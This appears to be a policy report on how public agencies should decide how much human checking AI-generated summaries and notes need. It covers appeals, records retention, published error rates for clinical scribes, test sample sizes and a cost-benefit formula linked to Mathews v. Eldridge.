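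In an invented example, an elderly man tells a social worker that his stairs will be the death of him. The tool's summary records that he has expressed thoughts of dying. The social worker saw him laugh and would correct the summary in seconds if they read it that afternoon. Six months later, a colleague who has never met him reads it while deciding whether he can safely live alone. The colleague has no reason to doubt the summary and can't check it if the council has deleted the recording.

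Such a note is therefore easiest to check and correct right after the conversation, before memories fade and other staff copy any errors into assessments and referrals. A council could require the social worker to confirm anything about suicide, abuse or violence separately before the note enters the file. That would catch false warnings but not real ones that the summary leaves out. To catch those omissions, the social worker could list the main risks from memory before reading the summary.

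The institute's interviewees disagreed about who was responsible for oversight. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises the result in its title, which also mentions a lack of training and guidance. Making social workers accountable is reasonable, since they know what the person said, but councils then have to give them time to read the notes.

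### Which prompts and outputs US agencies must keep

In the United States, federal law requires agencies to keep only recorded information that they make or receive in the course of public business and that is worth preserving, for example as evidence of decisions. A signed use-of-force report would almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear whether the prompt and first draft behind it would.

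The National Archives' August 2026 guidance exempts AI use for "personal convenience" and leaves agencies to judge which other prompts and outputs to keep. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that the guidance sets no "one size fits all" approach.

A duty to keep every prompt would be excessive, because it would preserve thousands of requests to shorten emails. But staff usually decide at the time which prompts are only for convenience, before anyone knows which text will matter. Even the final text may not show which passages AI wrote, as is the case with patient records at Veterans Affairs.

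An agency can set a stricter rule for itself. It could keep the prompt, the source material and the first output behind any generated text in a file about a person or group for as long as it keeps the file, much as California does for police reports. Storage costs little. The main drawback is privacy, because the agency would hold more copies of interviews and medical details and would have to restrict who can open them.

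### Whether appeals would find the errors

Officials often treat appeals as the last safeguard, and American agencies must offer them for high-impact AI when appropriate. For an appeal to expose an error in generated text, the person affected generally has to:

1. know that someone has made a decision about them
2. know that generated text contributed to it
3. see that text
4. have time to contest it before the harm is done

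Asylum applicants who are refused can usually appeal. But according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office does not share the output of its two AI tools with applicants, and reportedly does not tell them that officials use AI. In 2025 EIN reported that asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average, so even an applicant who wins could spend most of a year in uncertainty.

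A lawyer can sometimes challenge an error without knowing that AI was involved. If a refusal letter says the applicant was never arrested, but the transcript describes two arrests, the lawyer can win the point without asking what caused the mistake. The appeal corrects the decision, although the agency may never learn that its tool caused the error. An error is harder to challenge when the AI summary has only shaped the official's impression. If the summary leaves out the applicant's explanation for a wrong date, the official may doubt the whole account and then give other reasons in the refusal letter.

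Errors of that kind can easily go unnoticed. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 applicants because of errors that can be found only by reading the summaries. If 40 applicants learn that officials used AI, half of those obtain their summary, and 60% of those contest it in time, appeals expose 12 of the 100 errors. An agency that judges its tool by the number of successful appeals might conclude that the tool is very accurate.

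The Maccabi supporters knew about the ban because it was international news, but the match was only three weeks away. The police did not admit using Copilot until more than two months after the match. Someone with a false entry in their social care file may not yet have any decision to appeal. UK data protection law lets people request their records and ask for corrections, which helps those who suspect something is wrong.

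A defendant in California is better placed, because the police must give notice of the AI use and keep the draft. But most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, and a defendant may plead guilty before a lawyer has compared the report with the footage.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Appeals don't reveal mistaken approvals, because a claimant who gets a pension for an invented injury has no reason to complain and may not know about the mistake. Partial mistakes often go unchallenged too, because someone who receives 80% of the benefit they are owed may be relieved to get anything.

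The most serious errors benefit one person and endanger another. For example, a child might tell a social worker that a parent hits them, but the summary leaves it out and the council closes the case. The parent could challenge a decision to intervene but doesn't want to challenge this one, and the child doesn't know what the file contains. To find such omissions, someone has to compare summaries with recordings, both in cases the council has closed and in those it has pursued.

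## Working out how much checking a use needs

Comparing every summary with its recording would catch many of these omissions, but no agency has enough staff to do that for everything it generates. It has to choose which texts to check and how carefully. A short calculation can help, using four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a generated text contains a consequential error, meaning one that could change a decision, a treatment or what somebody does
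- *d*, the check's catch rate for those errors
- *L*, the average loss if such an error stands, whoever suffers it
- *c*, the cost of checking one text, including time spent on false alarms

Without a check, the expected loss per text is *p* × *L*. The check prevents *p* × *d* × *L* of this on average, so it is worth doing when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. An expected loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* remains because the check misses some errors.

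Suppose 2% of texts contain a consequential error, and a check catches 60% of those errors and costs $5 (five minutes of an official's time at $60 an hour). The check breaks even when *L* is *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*), or about $417. The table applies these invented figures to a routine email and to a summary that could lead an official to wrongly refuse a benefit.

| Per text | Routine email | Benefit summary |
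|---|---|---|
| Loss if an error stands | $50 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss with no check | $1.00 | $100 |
| Loss the check prevents | $0.60 | $60 |
| Cost of the check | $5 | $5 |
| Loss that remains after the check | $0.40 | $40 |

The check isn't worth doing for the email. It is clearly worth doing for the benefit summary, but $40 of expected loss per case remains, so the office should consider a more thorough check. If comparing the summary with the file takes half an hour and catches 90% of errors, it costs $30 and prevents $90 of loss. This slower check costs $25 more than the first and prevents $30 more in losses, so it is slightly better.

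Neither answer depends on precise figures. Even if 10% of emails had an error and the check caught them all, it would prevent only $5 of loss per email, the same as its cost. For the benefit summary, the check would still be worth its cost if only 0.5% of summaries had an error and it caught 30% of those errors. An agency needs good measurements mainly for uses near the break-even point. But it shouldn't assume a high catch rate, since physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. At a 30% catch rate, the break-even loss doubles to $833, and the check still saves a net $70 per benefit summary.

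Officials can use the same figures to decide whether to use AI at all. Suppose that writing a summary without AI takes half an hour and that 1% of these summaries have a consequential error. Each summary then costs $80, made up of $30 in time and $50 in expected loss. An AI summary with the five-minute check costs $45, made up of $5 in time and $40 in expected loss, so it is much better, ignoring the price of the software. If officials made such errors in only 0.2% of summaries, writing without AI would cost $40, which is less than the $45 for the AI summary.

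### Estimating the error rate

Medicine has some of the best data on *p*. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to look for errors in 450 clinical notes written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the only model tested. The notes came from 18 experiments, which varied the prompts and the steps for producing a note. Each experiment used 25 consultations, most of them mock primary care appointments. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

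| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors counted | Sentences in the note that the transcript didn't support | Relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note |
| All errors | 191 of 12,999 (1.5%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of fabrications) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications, though Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a fabrication was more likely than an omission to be major. The percentages don't show this difference because omissions are counted as a share of the sentences in the transcript and fabrications as a share of those in the note, and a transcript has far more sentences.

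All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. The overall rates also combine results from good and bad ways of using the model. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. The 25 notes it produced this way had 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 under an earlier prompt. Among the best experiments, one had one major fabrication and ten major omissions, and another had two major fabrications and no major omissions. This is the research on prompt wording that VA OIG cited.

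An agency therefore can't adopt 1.5% as its own rate. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, reported fabrication rates range from 1.47%, the figure from Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their systems on data from other institutions or populations and only one analysed the risks to patients.

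The agency also has to convert errors per sentence into errors per note, because a doctor relies on the whole note. Major fabrications appeared in 84 of 12,999 sentences, or 0.65%. If errors are independent, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)⁴⁰, or about 23%.

Errors usually aren't independent. If the model transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, it may repeat the mistake in the patient's history, the list of medicines and the treatment plan. If every affected note had three major fabrications, the same total would affect about 9% of notes. Clustering lowers the share of notes with an error but makes the affected notes worse. It also gives reviewers a reason to check the rest of a note more carefully once they have found one mistake.

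A newer study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), avoids this conversion by counting errors per note. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors rated 356 AI drafts of notes from their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and errors that risked serious harm if nobody corrected them in 5.3% (23 errors in 19 drafts).

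With a sample of this size, the true rate of drafts with a serious error could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. It could also be higher, because the doctors relied on memory, typically about four hours after the appointment. They had also volunteered to try the tool, so they may have viewed it more favorably than their colleagues would.

Even a rough rate like this is enough for some decisions. If a two-minute check by a doctor costs $6 and catches half of the serious errors, it saves more than it costs when a serious error causes an average loss of more than about $226. One wrong prescription could easily cost more than that.

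Some errors don't need a doctor to catch them. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information (about 2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. Nine of the 46 were wrong dates of birth. Software could catch those with almost no effort by comparing each date with the patient's existing record, which would leave staff more time to check drug names and doses.

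The evidence on how AI notes compare with human ones is mixed. In one of the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, notes written by clinicians had slightly more fabrications than the AI's but fewer omissions. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five standard visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Raters who didn't know the source of each note scored the human notes higher in every case. The scores measure quality rather than the number of consequential errors, so they can't be used as a value for *p*. But an agency shouldn't assume that an AI draft is as good as one by its own staff.

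### How many tests are enough

If an agency tests a tool on *n* files and the true rate of consequential errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 files, that chance is about 5%, so 300 tests without a consequential error support the claim that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. When *n* is more than about 30, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

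| Tests with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Staff time at half an hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1 hour |
| 20 | 14% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |

The first row is realistic. Ontario's procurement agency tested AI scribes for the province's doctors on just two simulated recordings, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Of the 20 scribes the agency approved, nine invented information, 12 recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two recordings were enough to reveal these problems, but if a scribe had made no errors in either, the agency would still have known almost nothing about its error rate. The vendors also produced the notes offline, so they could have run a recording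 several times and submitted the best result.

An agency can use these numbers with the cost formula to work out how much testing it needs before it can drop a check. The $5 check with a 60% catch rate costs more than it saves when *p* is below *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). For the $50 email, that threshold is about 17%, and 17 clean tests are enough to support a rate below it. For the $5,000 benefit summary, the threshold is 0.17%, and the office would need about 1,800 clean tests. Checking the summaries may well cost less than running that many tests.

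These calculations assume that the testers find every error. If they find only half, 300 clean tests support a true rate below 2%, not 1%. Even if they find every error, one error in 300 tests raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%. An agency that keeps testing until it gets 300 clean results in a row, and reports only those, understates the error rate.

Even a good test applies only to the conditions in which the agency ran it. If staff change the prompt, the results may no longer hold, as the jump from four major fabrications to 25 shows. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that different models also gave different results with the same prompt, so a vendor's update can have a similar effect. Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected to the coverage of the Ontario audit because the audit concerned scribes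 from 2024, and he said newer ones are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026)). He is probably right, but that is a reason for Ontario to test the newer versions, since the old versions' results, good or bad, are weak evidence of how the new ones perform.

A random sample may also include too few people from a small group to measure the tool's error rate for them. If 1% of a benefits office's claimants speak through an interpreter, a random sample of 300 files will include about three of theirs. Even if those three files contain no errors, the error rate for that group could be as high as 63%. The Veterans Health Administration researchers deliberately made some of their recordings difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. According to TechTarget, the AI tools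 were less consistent than the clinicians in these conditions. An agency should therefore add test cases from the groups for whom the tool is most likely to fail, and report their results separately.

As models improve, an agency should also be willing to check less. If a new version lowers the error rate for benefit summaries from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even loss for the $5 check rises from $417 to about $4,167. The check would then barely be worth its cost if an error caused a $5,000 loss, and it would no longer be worth it if reviewers also became less alert because errors were rarer.

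### The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts have weighed safeguards in a similar way since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, not just afterwards.

The Supreme Court's opinion, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), sets out three factors for deciding which procedures the Constitution requires:

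1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk that the current procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

The first factor corresponds roughly to *L*, the second to *p* and *d*, and the third mainly to *c*. The Court ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits don't depend on financial need, decisions about them usually turn on reliable medical reports, and he could see his file and respond in writing before the payments stopped. Hearings for everyone who asked would also be expensive. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, the Court had required a stronger safeguard, a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because the potential loss was greater. Recipients could lose the means to live while they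 waited.

The Court wrote that financial cost alone is not "a controlling weight", although at some point the cost of a safeguard can outweigh its benefit. It also pointed out that money spent protecting people who turn out not to qualify may come from those who do.

The parties disagreed about the error rate because they used different denominators. Of the appeals against denials at the reconsideration stage, 58.6% succeeded, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. The Court gave these figures limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean the first official had made a mistake. An agency that estimates *p* from successful appeals has the same problem, and it also misses errors that nobody appeals.

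The ruling has two weaknesses as a guide to checking AI. The Court judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A summariser that works for most claimants but fails those with unusual files could look acceptable by that standard. The Court also relied on Eldridge's access to the information in his file. If an official relies on an AI summary that the claimant never sees, the claimant can't correct it. *Adaptable Due Process*, a law review article about welfare, argues that courts may need to weigh the factors again because of later changes, including agencies' use of automated decisions to cut off benefits, which recipients find hard to challenge.

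### Social Security's review of disability awards

State agencies decide most claims for Social Security disability benefits, and Congress requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the awards they approve. These reviews check decisions made by people, but they illustrate the cost formula with real figures.

In the 2024 fiscal year, the Social Security Administration reviewed about 358,000 favourable state disability decisions and returned about 14,700 to the states for correction. According to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, it expected about 3,200 of the returned decisions to end as refusals after all appeals. The reviews cost $74 million, including appeals, and the agency estimated that they would save federal programmes $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes.

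That is about $207 per review. Roughly 0.9% of reviews led to a lasting refusal, and each of those saved about $291,000, so the average review prevented nearly $2,600 of loss. The 0.9% estimates *p* × *d*, because the agency knows how many errors its reviewers found but not how many they missed. The reviews would have broken even if each lasting refusal had saved only about $23,400.

The reviews return about $12 for every dollar spent, but extending them to every award would return as much per dollar only if the remaining awards were just as likely to be wrong and just as expensive. Returns already differ between programmes. Each dollar spent on reviews saved about $14 in the main disability insurance programme, but only $3.30 in the programme for people with low incomes. Reviewing more cases would probably still save more than it cost, but the agency would need to measure the return on the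 additional reviews to be sure.

The law requires checks only on decisions in the claimant's favour. Someone a state wrongly refuses can lose as much as the government loses on a wrong award, but that loss isn't counted in the savings. If a benefits office copied this approach for AI summaries, it would check only approvals, and people who were wrongly refused would have to appeal.

### Objections to the calculation

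Many people would object that rights can't be given a monetary value. No sum seems to capture what an asylum seeker loses when an official wrongly sends them back to a country where they face torture. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, made a similar criticism of *Eldridge*, arguing that the Court had concentrated on technique at the expense of values. Measuring *L* in money can also be unfair, because a $200 food benefit then counts for less than a $3,000 pension payment, although losing the food benefit may do more harm.

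This objection is right about what the formula can't settle, but an agency can compare two checks on the same decision without a price. With a fixed budget, it can choose the one that leaves fewer wrongful refusals. For the most important rights, it can also set a minimum standard that no saving can override. Ontario's scribe procurement had no such minimum. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in the province, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The procurement agency has agreed to set minimum scores in future, but it rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy and security more weight.

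Another objection is that the agency pays for the check while someone else suffers the loss. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $5,000 but the agency only $300, for reprocessing the claim after an appeal. If the agency counts only its own $300, the loss is below the $417 break-even point and the agency skips the check. An agency should therefore include the claimant's losses in its estimate of *L* and publish the estimate. Someone outside the project, such as an inspector general, could review it. Making the agency compensate people for its errors would also give it a financial reason to count their losses properly.

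Irreversible harm is harder to deal with. A benefits office can make up missed payments, although the money may come too late for someone who has lost their home, but no payment can undo a death from a drug allergy. Under the formula, checking is worthwhile in such cases because *L* is so large, but the formula doesn't show when the risk left after checking is too high to accept.

An agency can set a cap on *p* × (1 − *d*), the share of all texts that contain a severe error the check misses. If the cap is one in 10,000 and 2% of drafts contain a severe error, the check has to catch 99.5% of those drafts. No human reviewers in the experiments came close to that. The agency would have to find a more accurate tool, add independent checks or keep AI out of the task. If only 0.1% of drafts contained a severe error, catching 90% of them would be enough, though still difficult.

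Finally, an AI system can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, while a careless official can affect only their own files. In the invented benefits office with 40,000 files a year, a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate leave 320 errors uncaught. At $5,000 each, they cost $1.6 million a year, a total that is easy to overlook when the formula gives $40 per case. A faulty update could also make the tool drop deadlines from a fifth of all summaries overnight.

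Repeated errors are at least easier to detect. If a fifth of summaries lack a deadline, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one such summary. Even reviewers who notice only half of the omissions have about an 88% chance of finding one. An agency can therefore limit how many people a single fault harms by releasing each update to a small share of cases first, comparing a sample with the files, and stopping if it finds a serious error.

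### From stakes to checks

An agency should first apply the floors, caps and mandatory checks, then use the formula to decide whether further checks are worth their cost. The table below suggests a starting point for common uses. It is this report's own synthesis of the evidence and calculations above, not any government's rule. The test sizes are judgments that an agency should adjust to its own error rates and losses.

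| Stakes | Examples | Before use | Checks on outputs | Monitoring and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: easy to notice and fix | Email about a rota, internal newsletter | About 20 realistic tests | The author reads the text once | Ordinary complaints |
| Wide: may mislead many people or shape policy | Public report, draft regulation | Rules on which tasks staff may give to AI | Look up every source; read those behind the main findings | A named official approves the checks and corrects errors |
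| Direct: the user acts before any official sees the answer | Chatbot on benefits or tax | At least 300 questions for each important topic | Automatic checks; refusal or handover on topics that fail the tests | Experts grade a random sample every month |
| Serious: affects one person's income or job, mostly reversible | Summary of a benefits claim or job application | At least 300 files, with omissions and fabrications counted separately | Compare with the file before every refusal; sample the approvals | Planted errors to measure the catch rate; new tests after each update |
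| Severe: irreversible, or threatens life or liberty | Medication summary, asylum interview, police evidence, child protection | Up to 3,000 cases, with extra cases from groups at risk | A person checks every critical fact against the original record and decides independently | A cap on uncaught errors; no use of AI if the agency can't show that it meets the cap |
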